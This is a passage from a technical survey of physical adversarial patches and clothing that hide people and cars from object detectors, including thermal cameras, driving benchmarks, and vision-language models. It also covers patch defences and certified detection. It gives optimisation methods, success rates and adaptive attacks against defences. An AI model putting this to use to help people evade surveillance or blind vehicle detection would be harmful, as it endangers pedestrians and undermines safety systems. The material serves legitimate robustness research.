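The appendix lists 48 videos for each version, so 39.6% corresponds to 19 videos and 4.2% to two. The weighting raises the share of hidden frames by 15 points but makes the wearer far more likely to stay hidden for a whole video. Even with the weighting, the detector found the wearer at least once in about 60% of the videos, which lasted only three seconds each.

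The camera looked down steeply, at about 65 degrees, which probably helped the attack. In Zhou and colleagues' digital tests, every rival method became more effective as the camera moved from 40 to 70 degrees above the horizontal. An attack designed to confuse trackers rose from 7% to 53%. This is probably because YOLOv3 struggles to detect people from above whatever they wear, but the published comparisons don't include ordinary clothing, which would show how often this happens. The steep angle may also explain why the hat matters so much. Zhou and colleagues say the hat works because the head is a strong cue for detectors, but a hat also covers much of what the camera sees of a person from above.

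The outfit transferred better than earlier clothing. In the same physical videos, it hid the wearer from YOLOv8 in 84% of frames, from YOLOX in 81%, from SSD in 70% and from Deformable DETR in 63%. The viewpoint could again explain part of this improvement.

*VFACamou* (2026) presents clothing for people filmed from above by drones. It argues that lowering the "person" score is not enough, because the detector may still draw an accurate box around the wearer. However, one of its conditions for success is that the boxes on the wearer carry some other label, and an accurate box labelled "dog" would also show an operator that something was there.

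### AdvTiles

*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) also uses camouflage, but aims for finer control than AdvCaT, where moving a control point can change the pattern across a whole region. It builds the garment from a set of 76 small tiles, each with adjustable colour areas and borders, and optimises both the tiles and their arrangement. The loss penalises arrangements in which neighbouring tiles don't match along their shared edge. The software renders the clothes on a three-dimensional person in sun, rain, dusk and darkness.

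In computer-generated images, AdvTiles hid the person from YOLOv5 in 97.5% of cases, compared with 73.6% for AdvCaT and 12.8% for random camouflage. Wang and colleagues also report 39.1% for AdvTexture with a single piece of the texture on the clothing, and 96.9% with the texture repeated over the whole outfit, as its inventors intended. The same change raised AdvReal from 72.5% to 97.2%. The three full-coverage patterns differ by about as much as results vary between runs, so on this test AdvTiles is no stronger than the other two, which date from 2022 and 2025. Its advantage would have to be its appearance, but the main paper includes only pictures and no ratings by observers.

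The tests at different distances and angles have the same weakness, because they use the single-piece versions of the older patterns. AdvTiles's success rate fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres, while the rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2%. So at 9 metres, much of the apparent success may come from people YOLOv5 would have missed anyway.

In the physical test, Wang and colleagues report success rates above 90% at most viewing angles in a full circle around the wearer, and almost no effect from ordinary camouflage. They also show three pedestrians side by side, but the caption and the text differ on which one is wearing AdvTiles and which one is wearing AdvCaT.

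They also tested AdvCaT, whose printed clothes worked at some angles and failed at others, a less even result than the original paper reported. In the digital tests at 9 metres, AdvCaT scored 29.1%, worse than random camouflage. Zhou and colleagues measured 41% for AdvCaT on YOLOv3 from their steep camera angles, compared with 95% in its inventors' own digital test. These results suggest that AdvCaT's success depends heavily on the detector and the camera position, but they don't refute the original results, because both groups were promoting rival methods and used different conditions.

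The headline results for printed clothing come from very different tests. A dash marks a condition that the main paper doesn't give:

| Clothing | Detector | Wearers | Distance | Confidence threshold | IoU limit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial T-shirt | YOLOv2 | – | Several | 0.7 | – | 57% |
| AdvTexture T-shirt | YOLOv2 | 3 | 2 m | 0.1–0.9, averaged | 0.5 | 74% |
| AdvCaT | Faster R-CNN | 3 | 3 m | 0.5 | 0.1 | 86% |
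| Sequence-level outfit | YOLOv3 | – | 3 m at the start | 0.3 | 0.1 | 86% |
| AdvTiles | – | – | – | – | – | Over 90% at most angles |

The T-shirt test used a more lenient confidence threshold than the AdvCaT and sequence-level tests, so progress since 2020 is probably greater than the success rates suggest. The figures for the last two outfits come from their designers.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which depends on a surface's temperature and how readily the material emits heat, so printed colours hardly affect the image. Members of the Tsinghua group first attacked thermal pedestrian detectors with small bulbs in 2021. Their 2022 paper, *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, presents clothing designed to hide the wearer from several angles.

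Some systems pair a thermal camera with an ordinary one, so clothing that fools only one camera may not evade detection. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes clothes with separate patterns for the two cameras. Five volunteers wore them in groups of two to four. For comparison, they also wore ordinary and randomly patterned clothes, or held a patch made with an earlier method. Zhu and colleagues report that, at a range of distances and angles, the clothes evaded several detectors that combine the two images in different ways.

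The random patterns are a useful control because they show whether unusual materials alone can confuse the detectors. The comparison with the earlier method is less fair because a hand-held patch covers much less of the body than a set of clothes. Zhu and colleagues left out two other rival methods because they couldn't obtain the special materials they require, such as heat-reflecting film. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), by Long, Jiang and colleagues, also targets both kinds of camera.

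### Shirts on sale

A website began selling T-shirts with the Thys pattern in 2019, without having to show that they worked. Two of the studies above suggest how such a shirt might perform, although neither tested the product. Xu and colleagues' flat patch, made with the same method and printed on a T-shirt, hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 18% of frames and from Faster R-CNN in 14%. Hu and colleagues printed the original pattern on clothes and found that it worked against YOLOv2 from the front at 2 metres but became less effective as the wearer turned.

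A shop's version could do better or worse, depending on the size of the print, its colours and the fabric.

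## Comparing attacks across many detectors: PADetBench

Physical attacks cannot be ranked by their published success rates because the studies use different detectors, patch sizes and distances, and define success differently.

Suppose a patch lowers a detector's confidence score for a person from 0.90 to 0.45. The attack succeeds if the confidence threshold is 0.5, because the detector no longer reports the person, but the attack fails if the threshold is 0.25.

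Average precision may not change, because it depends on the order of the detections and not on their scores. Suppose an attack lowers the scores of all ten people in a test set from 0.90 to 0.45, which hides them at a threshold of 0.5. If the only false detection scores 0.30, average precision is 100% before and after the attack. If the false detection scores 0.60, average precision falls to about 91%. If the evaluator discards detections below 0.5 before computing average precision, it falls to zero.

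*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) measured this effect on Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in text. The same patch succeeded against the smaller version in 4.5% of cases at a threshold of 0.1, 29.3% at 0.2, 63.6% at 0.3 and 81.2% at 0.4.

Averaging can also mislead. MohajerAnsari and colleagues point out that success averaged over simulated transformations may differ from success on the plain camera view.

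### The same scenes for every attack

In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) compared attacks in the driving simulator CARLA, where they could put each pattern on the same object in the same scene and leave everything else unchanged. For each attack, they rendered 7,200 images by combining three objects, three places, ten weather conditions, five distances, eight horizontal camera directions and two vertical ones.

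The benchmark has 23 attacks: eight on vehicles, twelve on people and three on traffic signs. Lian and colleagues ran 48 detectors on the resulting images, and on clean and randomly patterned versions of the vehicles and people. They also varied single factors such as the weather, which brought the total to 8,256 evaluations.

PADetBench used patterns that earlier researchers had computed and didn't optimise new ones for the 48 detectors. For most detectors, it therefore measures how well patterns optimised against one detector transfer to another.

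The success rate here is the relative drop in a standard accuracy measure, usually recall, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a success rate of 25%. It is negative if the detector finds more objects with the pattern than without it.

### Camouflage for a whole car

Several of the vehicle attacks cover the entire car, so that some of the pattern is visible from every side. To compute such a pattern, the attacker needs to know how a change in the paint affects the image. This takes a differentiable renderer, which is software that draws a three-dimensional model and also supplies gradients. The optimisation has the general form

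$$\min_{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,c}\Big[L\Big(f\big(m_c\odot R(T,c)+(1-m_c)\odot x\big)\Big)\Big]$$

where $T$ is the texture on the car and $R(T,c)$ is the car as seen from camera position $c$. The mask $m_c$ marks the pixels that the car covers, $x$ is a background picture, $f$ is the detector and $L$ is its score for the car.

Suppose a pixel on a shaded car door shows 70% of texture point A and 30% of point B, at half brightness. If the gradient for that pixel is $g$, the renderer passes $0.35g$ to A and $0.15g$ to B. When the camera is on the other side of the car, both points are hidden and receive no gradient. Averaging over many camera positions therefore gives each part of the car a colour that works from the directions where it is visible.

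The results depend on how well the renderer reproduces real light and materials. Lian and colleagues consider current differentiable renderers too limited in this respect.

### Which detectors still find the car

The strongest vehicle attack overall was ACTIVE, a full-surface camouflage that Suryanto and colleagues published in 2023. The table gives recall and mAP in per cent, both at an IoU of 0.5, for clean cars, cars with random noise on the surface and cars with ACTIVE:

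| Detector | Recall: clean / noise / ACTIVE | mAP: clean / noise / ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6 / 47.9 / 26.8 | 77.2 / 37.5 / 14.1 |
| YOLOv5 | 97.5 / 97.9 / 96.7 | 88.6 / 76.0 / 74.4 |
| YOLOv8 | 97.5 / 91.9 / 90.3 | 92.9 / 79.1 / 76.1 |
| DETR | 74.6 / 32.8 / 23.2 | 63.6 / 11.4 / 4.8 |
| Deformable DETR | 95.4 / 90.7 / 70.4 | 82.7 / 64.2 / 37.1 |
| DINO | 97.5 / 89.5 / 88.3 | 78.0 / 35.1 / 23.6 |
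| DDQ | 98.3 / 97.6 / 97.2 | 80.9 / 55.0 / 45.7 |

Lian and colleagues say that ACTIVE's success rate exceeds 70%. Its highest rate by recall, their main measure, is 69%, against DETR. The rate against DETR reaches 92% when measured by mAP.

Random noise accounts for much of the damage. ACTIVE lowers Faster R-CNN's recall by 58 points, but noise alone lowers it by 37. Another camouflage, 3D²Fool, does less harm than noise, leaving recall at 75.2%, but the test is unfair because 3D²Fool was designed to mislead systems that estimate distance from a single image.

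Lian and colleagues rate the YOLO series, RTMDet, a detector with an EfficientNet backbone and the transformer DDQ as the most robust. The rating holds for the YOLO models whether robustness is measured by recall or mAP, but for DDQ it depends on using recall. The ACTIVE attack barely changes DDQ's recall but cuts its mAP from 80.9 to 45.7, so the attack's success rate is 1% by recall and 44% by mAP.

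Lian and colleagues prefer recall because the share of objects that a detector misses is one minus the recall. But recall in this kind of evaluation normally counts a correct box even if its score is very low. DDQ probably still draws a box around almost every camouflaged car but gives many of those boxes lower scores than its false detections. With an ordinary confidence threshold, it might then miss many of the cars. (Lian and colleagues call the 0.5 in these measures a confidence threshold, but in standard notation it is the IoU limit, and DDQ's results fit the standard meaning better.)

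PADetBench also suggests that DDQ resists attacks because attention lets it use the whole image. Attention alone can't explain the resistance, because DETR also uses it and is the most vulnerable detector in the table. Longer training doesn't explain the difference either, since DETR trained for 150 passes through the data and DDQ for 12.

The older attacks are hardly better than noise against the newer YOLO models. Lian and colleagues conclude that attacks have fallen behind detectors. Their results support this for patterns taken from earlier papers, but an attacker who computed a new camouflage for YOLOv8 might do much better.

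### Why the attacks on people did worse

Most attacks on people had success rates below 20%. AdvTexture was the most effective, but it lowered Faster R-CNN's recall only from 69.0% to 61.5%. The patch by Thys and colleagues lowered recall to 63.9%, and AdvCaT, whose printed clothes had hidden the wearer from Faster R-CNN in 86% of frames, lowered it only to 68.5%.

Some patterns even helped. YOLOX, another one-stage detector, found 73.1% of people in AdvTexture and 68.5% of people in ordinary clothes.

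Lian and colleagues think the vehicle attacks did better because their designers optimised them in three dimensions, whereas most attacks on people use flat patches. AdvCaT is an exception, since its designers also used a three-dimensional model. Another possible explanation is that the simulated people are easy to recognise from their outline, whatever they wear. In the noise control, noise on the clothes lowered Faster R-CNN's recall for people by less than one point.

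The benchmark also changes how some patterns are used. Patches on the front of the body did much worse when the camera moved around the person, so Lian and colleagues spread them over the whole surface. This makes the comparison more even, but it no longer tests the patches as their designers intended. Spreading them may not help them either, since Hu and colleagues had found that pieces of a tiled Thys patch worked much less well than a complete one. AdvCaT may also have been less effective in the benchmark, because its colours were arranged for the seams of one particular shirt and pair of trousers.

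### Distance, angle and weather

All three factors strongly affect the attacks. To find out why their results were lower than those in the original papers, Lian and colleagues repeated several vehicle attacks on YOLOv7 without rain, snow, fog, night scenes or distant cameras, and the attacks became noticeably more effective. The earlier success rates may therefore be accurate for a nearby car in good weather but too high for the conditions in which a driving system has to work.

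The tests of individual factors used only 100 images each, so small differences between attacks in one kind of weather or at one distance are weak evidence that one attack is stronger.

### What the simulator leaves out

The simulator applies the pattern directly to the model's surface and leaves out the effects of printing, paint, fabric, and a real camera's sensor and exposure. Schack and colleagues' comparison of real and simulated lighting suggests that these omissions could change the results considerably.

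Lian and colleagues defend the realism of their images with a small quiz, asking readers to pick out the simulated images from a set in which every image is simulated. The quiz shows that the images can fool people, but a detector may respond to differences from real photographs that people don't notice.

The fit of YOLOv8's boxes gives some reason for doubt. On clean cars, its mAP is 92.9 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but only 27.6 averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it finds the cars but its boxes match the simulator's true boxes poorly. The simulator may define a car's edges differently from the labels on the detector's training photographs. If many correct boxes barely pass the threshold, a pattern that shifts them slightly will count as hiding the car.

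### Photographs of printed patches

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) instead gave up control over the scene. They computed 60 patches for a creation attack, one for each combination of ten objects (such as an apple or a person), two shapes and three detectors. They printed the patches about 25 centimetres wide and gave them to 20 volunteers, who took 1,011 photographs of them in public places with their phones. The patch usually covered about 2% of the image.

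An attack succeeded if the detector reported an object on the patch with a confidence above 0.3. The box needed an IoU of only 0.1 with the patch and could be at most twice its size, which excluded larger objects such as a bench on which the patch was lying. The table gives success rates in per cent when the detector was the one used to compute the patch:

| Detector | Intended object: edited images / photographs | Any object: edited images / photographs |
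|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 / 17 | 89 / 43 |
| SSD | 23 / 6 | 70 / 20 |
| RetinaNet | 39 / 3 | 78 / 29 |

The patches often made a detector report an object, but rarely the one the attacker wanted. Even the higher figures for "any object" are hard to interpret, because the volunteers didn't photograph any unoptimised patterns for comparison. In edited images, the detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, which suggests that shape and bright colours alone caused some of these detections.

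Patch size, as well as printing, seems to contribute to the drop from edited images to photographs. The patches covered 5 to 25% of the edited images, much more than in most photographs. Faster R-CNN patches that covered less than 10% of the picture produced the intended label in 7% of edited images and 15% of photographs. The attack succeeded in all nine photographs where a Faster R-CNN patch covered 10 to 20%. Size therefore seems to matter more than printing for the intended label. However, the rate at which small patches produced any label still fell from 80% in edited images to 41% in photographs.

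How well the patches transferred depended on the detectors involved. Patches computed on SSD made Faster R-CNN detect the intended object in 14% of photographs, more than twice the rate on SSD itself. Patches computed on RetinaNet made Faster R-CNN detect it in only 1%.

APRICOT can't confirm or refute the results from CARLA, because its patches make detectors report objects that aren't there, while most of the simulated patterns hide real ones. It does show how much an attack's success can vary when nobody controls the distance or the light. Researchers also use the photographs to test defences, and *Segment and Complete* (2021) added exact outlines of the patches for this purpose.

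### New patches for newer detectors

The journal version of *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025) still covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors, none of which is an open-vocabulary model like Grounding DINO. Liang and colleagues tested three such models along with RT-DETRv2, a fast transformer, and two recent YOLO versions, computing a separate patch for each detector with full access to its weights.

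They pasted each patch onto the centre of a person in photographs that show only one person. Each side of the patch was half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. They counted an image only if the detector still found the person with a plain grey patch in the same place, so that covering part of the body could not by itself count as a success.

An attack counted as successful if none of the detector's "person" boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the person's true box. The confidence threshold was 0.5 for the first three models in the table and 0.3 for the others. The driving images come from Waymo, and the patches were not trained on them.

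| Detector | Success, ordinary photographs | Success, driving images | No box at all, driving images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11 | 78.3% | 86.1% | 81.5% |
| YOLO26 | 65.3% | 38.7% | 31.0% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9% | 80.4% | 61.2% |
| YOLO-World | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Grounding DINO, small | 63.6% | 62.1% | 8.8% |
| Grounding DINO, large | 54.9% | 40.2% | 1.4% |

A transformer design gives no clear protection here. RT-DETRv2 did about as well as YOLO26 on ordinary photographs and much worse on driving images. Finding objects by name doesn't reliably protect a detector either, because Grounding DINO was far more vulnerable than YOLO-World. YOLO-World's result is encouraging, but Liang and colleagues used the same number of training rounds and the same learning rate for every model, so an attack tuned to YOLO-World might succeed more often.

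Some of the photographs come from a collection of people wearing adversarial T-shirts designed for older detectors. All six detectors found the wearer in all 41 test images from this collection. With newly computed patches pasted on, YOLO11 and YOLO26 missed or misplaced the wearer in every image. The new patches had an advantage, since their training set included 163 pictures from the same collection, but results with the old shirts are evidently a poor guide to what a new attack can do.

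The threshold affects this comparison too. At 0.1, the larger Grounding DINO looks the most robust of the six, with a success rate of 3.6%, compared with 34.7% for RT-DETRv2 and 67.2% for YOLO11. But a low threshold lets through more boxes, any of which can count as finding the person, and the measure doesn't penalize false alarms.

The last column of the table shows that, on driving images, the larger Grounding DINO almost always reported a person somewhere. In 18.0% of cases its box fitted the patch, and in another 20.9% it fitted neither the patch nor the whole person. Liang and colleagues consider such errors more dangerous than a missing box because the rest of the system can't recognise them. This is plausible for a car that judges distance from the size of the box. But a surveillance camera would still raise an alarm, since a box on the patch is also on the person. Even a box around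 the head and chest can count as a failure.

Liang and colleagues also tested five small vision-language models, which answer questions about images and can give an object's position as text. The models' failure rates ranged from 9.2% to 57.7%. MiniCPM-V 4.6 had the lowest, but its rate rose to as much as 42.7% when the researchers reworded the request to locate the person and left the patch unchanged.

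Liang and colleagues printed none of these patches, so the evidence on printed patterns against transformers still comes from tests such as the one with the outfit that Zhou's group computed for YOLOv3.

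## Defences: masking the patch, certified detection and adversarial training

Almost every attack described so far was tested on an undefended detector. One exception was the YOLOv2 that Saha and colleagues retrained to rely less on an object's surroundings. Most defences against patches try to find the patch and cover it. Certified defences come with a proof that no patch of a given size can hide certain objects. Adversarial training trains the detector on attacked images and leaves the input image unchanged.

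### Finding the patch and covering it

A removal defence estimates which pixels belong to the patch, paints over them and passes the result to an ordinary detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such methods. The oldest, local gradient smoothing (LGS), looks for areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply and smooths them. Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a small network trained to label each pixel as patch or background. NAPGuard is an object detector trained to find patches, including those that resemble ordinary pictures. PAD, which needs no training on patches, splits the image into regions with Segment Anything, a large general-purpose segmentation model, and picks out those that differ from their surroundings in both content and appearance.

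The other five find patches in different ways. NutNet is a network trained to reproduce only clean images, so it reproduces patches badly, and the error shows where they are. DIFFender uses a diffusion model to locate the patch and repaint it. Zmask looks for unusually strong activations inside the detector, and Jedi looks for areas with unpredictable pixel values (high entropy). Adversarial YOLO adds "patch" to the classes that a YOLO model can detect.

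Most attackers already remove some of these clues by penalising abrupt colour changes so that the pattern still works when photographed. According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, smoothing no longer eliminates such patches. In the benchmark, LGS therefore covers the suspicious areas, as the other methods do. The choice of filling matters little, although black worked better than grey, and reconstructing the hidden background helped some defences but not others.

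### Nine defences on the same patches

The benchmark's dataset, APDE, contains 94 patches computed with 13 attacks on 11 detectors. Zheng and colleagues pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs from INRIA Person and COCO to make 94,000 images. The 13 attacks are less varied than they appear, since three are versions of T-SEA, two are versions of AdvTexture, and five others cover only one or two detectors each.

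The table gives AP for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The worst case is the lowest score across all combinations of attack and detector.

| Defence | AP under attack, mean | AP under attack, worst case | AP on clean images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | 92.7 | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 89.4 | 71 ms |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 91.4 | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 92.7 | 459 ms |
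| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | 86.6 | 832 ms |
| Adversarial YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 | 92.7 | 62 ms |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 92.7 | 44 ms |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 87.9 | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 | 91.0 | 417 ms |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 86.6 | 12 s |

The top three defences have nearly the same mean score. NutNet has the best worst-case score and the lowest attack success rate in Zheng and colleagues' chart. But it lowers the score on clean images by three points, while NAPGuard doesn't lower it at all. PAD takes 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

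The score of 30.7 without a defence looks too low, which makes all nine defences look better than they are. The paper lists results for five of the eight attacks run on every detector, and without a defence these average 51.9. Even if the other three attacks had reduced AP to zero, the average of the eight would be 32.4, so 30.7 and 51.9 can't both be right unless they cover different detectors. On the five listed attacks, NutNet and PAD raise AP by about 25 points instead of 45, and SAC raises it by 9 instead of 30. On YOLOv7, which resisted the patches best, NutNet lowered AP under attack from 65.1 to 63.7, and DIFFender lowered it to 56.5.

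Earlier papers often judged a defence by how accurately it located the patch, but this is a poor guide to how well it protects the detector. Against T-SEA patches, NAPGuard's masks had an IoU of 77% with the true patches and PAD's only 24%, but AP differed much less, at 79.2 with NAPGuard and 73.6 with PAD. Hu and colleagues had found that incomplete patches lose much of their effect, so a defence may not need to cover the whole patch.

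Defences recovered the least accuracy against patches that resemble ordinary pictures. PAD did best against the GAN patch, raising AP from 73.5 to 83.2. The gain was small partly because this patch had done less damage to begin with. Other researchers had blamed fine detail, which they thought blends into the background in natural-looking patches. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking patches and others, and concluded that the defences struggled because natural-looking patches differ from the ones they had learned to recognise.

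Retraining supports this explanation. SAC, Adversarial YOLO and NAPGuard gained 15 points of AP on average after training on APDE. The most informative tests used two patterns that Zheng and colleagues had left out of the training data. SAC's AP rose from 34.3 to 64.5 on the adversarial T-shirt and from 4.2 to 71.3 on the pattern from *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, but Adversarial YOLO's rose only from 18.3 to 22.4 on the cloak pattern. Training on the APRICOT photographs, whose patches cause false detections instead of hiding people, made NAPGuard worse.

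The benchmark also includes a patch that makes detectors report a person who isn't there. PAD and NutNet eliminated these false detections on all six detectors tested. Adversarial YOLO slightly increased the attack's effect on five of them, because it sometimes classified the patch as a person too.

### When the defence covers the person

For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 of the patches and captured 540 frames with a phone. They varied the distance (3, 6 and 9 metres), the angle (up to 90 degrees to either side) and the light (five levels). The attacks weakened with distance. The defences did worst within 30 degrees of straight ahead, where AP was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles, presumably because more of the patch was visible there.

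PAD fell behind many of the other defences in this test. It found the patches, but it also tended to classify people as patches and cover them, so the detector still missed the people. A person in front of a plain wall may well fit PAD's description of a patch, a region that doesn't match its surroundings. There was little sign of this problem in the digital test, where PAD had lowered performance on clean images by only 1.3 points.

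With only 18 frames per patch, the test can't cover every combination of distance, angle and light. It is good evidence that PAD's digital results don't carry over to real scenes, but weaker evidence for the exact effect of each condition.

### An attacker who knows the defence

The attackers in these tests ignored the defence when computing their patches, whereas an adaptive attacker accounts for it. Against NAPGuard and Adversarial YOLO, Zheng and colleagues added the defence's own output to the loss, to optimise the patch both to hide the person and to escape the patch detector. Against LGS, they made the patch smoother. Adaptive attacks bypassed SAC easily but barely affected PAD.

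PAD's result may reflect the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the defence. PAD uses Segment Anything in a way that blocks gradients, so Zheng and colleagues couldn't optimise a patch against it directly and instead tried to make the patch match its surroundings. An attacker who approximated the missing gradients, or used only output scores as PatchBandit does, might succeed where this attempt failed. DIFFender also resisted attack better than NutNet, and Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of DIFFender's diffusion model.

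In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recomputed three attacks against ten earlier defences on Faster R-CNN. Without a defence, the Thys patch reduced AP for people from 96.2 to 37.3. The recomputed patch reduced it to 24.1 with LGS, 47.0 with NAPGuard, 57.1 with SAC and 64.4 with Jedi. The paper's text names SAC as the best of these four, but its table shows Jedi. Against AdvTexture and AdvCaT, the two clothing patterns from Tsinghua University, none of the ten defences achieved an AP above 6.0.

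Masking the pattern does little against adversarial clothing, because a mask over a printed shirt and trousers also hides most of the person. This is consistent with the group's finding that a single set of adversarial clothes hid its wearers from nine defended detectors. Li and colleagues tested ten defences, but not PAD or NutNet.

### DetectorGuard: a detection or an alarm

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed, even one adapted to the defence. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) gave the first such proof for patches that hide objects. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that only estimates whether each part of the image contains an object.

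Each feature in the second network depends on a small square of the image, $r$ pixels wide, and neighbouring squares start $s$ pixels apart. A patch $p$ pixels wide can therefore corrupt at most

$$\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

features in each direction. If the patch is 42 pixels wide, the squares are 33 pixels wide and they start 8 pixels apart, the limit is 10. In an ordinary detector, where a feature can depend on the entire image, the same patch could affect every feature. The second network then combines its features in a way that limits the influence of a corrupted few, for example by majority vote.

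DetectorGuard compares the two outputs. If the second network finds an object where the detector has no box, the system raises an alarm and withholds its detections. If the detector has a box where the second network finds nothing, the system keeps the box, because the second network often misses objects. This rule keeps accuracy on clean images within about 1% of the ordinary detector's.

For a certified object, the proof guarantees either a box on part of the object or an alarm. Alarms also occur without an attack. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) reports that DetectorGuard, run with the one-stage detector YOLOR, raised false alarms on 5.2% of clean PASCAL VOC images and 2.4% of clean COCO images. At 30 frames a second, 2.4% means a false alarm every 1.4 seconds on average. An attacker could also set off alarms on purpose to stop the system from working, and each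 one would count as a successful defence under the proof.

### ObjectSeeker: many partly covered copies

ObjectSeeker needs no alarm and no second network. It assumes that the image contains at most one patch, of unknown size, shape and position, and works as follows:

1. Draw 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones across the image.
2. For each line, make two copies of the image and black out everything on one side of the line in the first copy and everything on the other side in the second.
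3. Run an ordinary detector on the 120 copies and on the original image.
4. Delete each box from a masked copy if a box of the same class from the original image covers more than 60% of it.
5. Merge the remaining boxes that overlap strongly, and add them to the boxes from the original image.

On an image 416 pixels wide, the lines are about 13 pixels apart. If a patch covers the left side of a pedestrian, one of the lines runs just to the right of the patch. The copy with everything to the left of that line blacked out contains no patch pixels, so the attacker cannot influence what the detector finds in that copy.

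Step 4 looks like a weak point, because the attacker does control the boxes on the original image and could use one to delete the good box. The proof shows why this fails. Let $g$ be the pedestrian's true box, $b_m$ the box found on the masked copy and $b$ a box that deletes it. Then

$$\frac{|g\cap b|}{|g|}>\frac{0.6\,|b_m|-|b_m\setminus g|}{|g|}$$

where $|\cdot|$ is an area and $b_m\setminus g$ is the part of $b_m$ outside the pedestrian. Suppose the pedestrian's box is 100 by 200 pixels and the mask hides the left 40. The detector draws a box of 60 by 200 pixels around the visible part, all of it inside the true box. Any box that deletes it must cover more than 60% of its 12,000 pixels, or 7,200, which is 36% of the pedestrian. The attacker can therefore delete the good box only by providing another "person" box on the same pedestrian.

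An object is certified if the defence works for every possible position of the patch. The check requires the object's true box and a stated patch size, so researchers can run it on labelled test images, but it can't be used in a car on the road to determine which pedestrians the guarantee covers.

Certified recall is the share of all objects that pass the check. The table gives this percentage for the YOLOR detector and one square patch that covers 1% of the image. On a 416 by 416 image, such a patch is about 42 pixels wide.

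| Position of the patch | VOC: DetectorGuard | VOC: ObjectSeeker | COCO: DetectorGuard | COCO: ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of the image away | 32.7 | 58.9 | 13.7 | 41.5 |
| Closer, but not on the object | 25.1 | 46.7 | 8.0 | 28.8 |
| On the object | 12.0 | 18.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 |

Xiang and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that ObjectSeeker finds 80% of the objects in clean VOC images and 60% in COCO. The defence lowers AP on clean images by about one point.

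The guarantee is most useful against patches like DPatch, which affect objects elsewhere in the image. Certified recall barely changes even when such a patch covers 10% of the image. The guarantee is much weaker against someone who wears the patch, since more than four out of five objects have no guarantee even when the patch is small. An object without a guarantee may still be hard to hide, because the check only shows what the defence can prove.

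By default, the guarantee also counts an object as detected if a box overlaps it at all, so a "person" box around just a foot or around the whole image would qualify. That may be enough for a burglar alarm, but not for a car that has to judge where the pedestrian is. With a different merging rule and a required IoU of at least 0.5, ObjectSeeker certifies about 50% of VOC objects and 40% of COCO objects, but only against patches well away from them.

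In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, ObjectSeeker scored an AP of 69.2 on YOLOv3 against a T-SEA patch, while NutNet scored 87.4. This comparison favours NutNet, because the attacker made no attempt to evade NutNet. AP also penalises the partial boxes that ObjectSeeker's guarantee allows.

The main drawback is computing time. ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image, while DetectorGuard needs about twice the normal computation. Using eight graphics processors makes ObjectSeeker 6.6 times faster, and with other savings, such as smaller images, Xiang and colleagues reach 40 milliseconds per image. However, few cars or cameras could carry eight graphics processors.

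Defending against two patches requires pairs of masks, and 120 masks form more than 7,000 pairs. Xiang and colleagues tested this defence with 40 masks on 200 images and certified 5.1% of objects against two patches placed on the object. They checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of patch positions, so the true figure may be lower.

### A texture over the whole scene

*Adversarial Background* (Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues, 2025) presented a texture that covers the full scene. In simulation, it lowered YOLOv5s's recall for people by 43 points, and by 35 points with the ObjectSeeker defence active. Displayed on a 70-inch monitor, it prevented detection in 70% of video frames.

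The attack defeats ObjectSeeker in practice, as Onoda and colleagues say, but it doesn't invalidate its proof, which applies only if at least one mask removes every pixel the attacker controls. Each mask leaves part of the image visible, so if the texture extends across the image, some of it remains in every copy and the attacker can influence all 121 runs.

The attack is harder to carry out than one with a small patch, because the texture has to fill the camera's view. A 70-inch widescreen monitor is about 1.55 metres wide, so a camera with a 60-degree field of view would have to be within 1.3 metres of the screen for it to span the picture.

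Clothing causes a similar problem without covering the scene. A mask that removes a printed shirt and trousers has to black out everything below the neck, so the detector would have to recognise the person from the head alone. The hat in the outfit by Zhou and colleagues covers part of the head as well. The proof still holds, but it is unlikely to certify the wearer.

### Training on patches and faint noise

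Adversarial training doesn't need to find the pattern or mask it. At each training step, it searches for a change $\delta$ that raises the detector's loss, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ L_d\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

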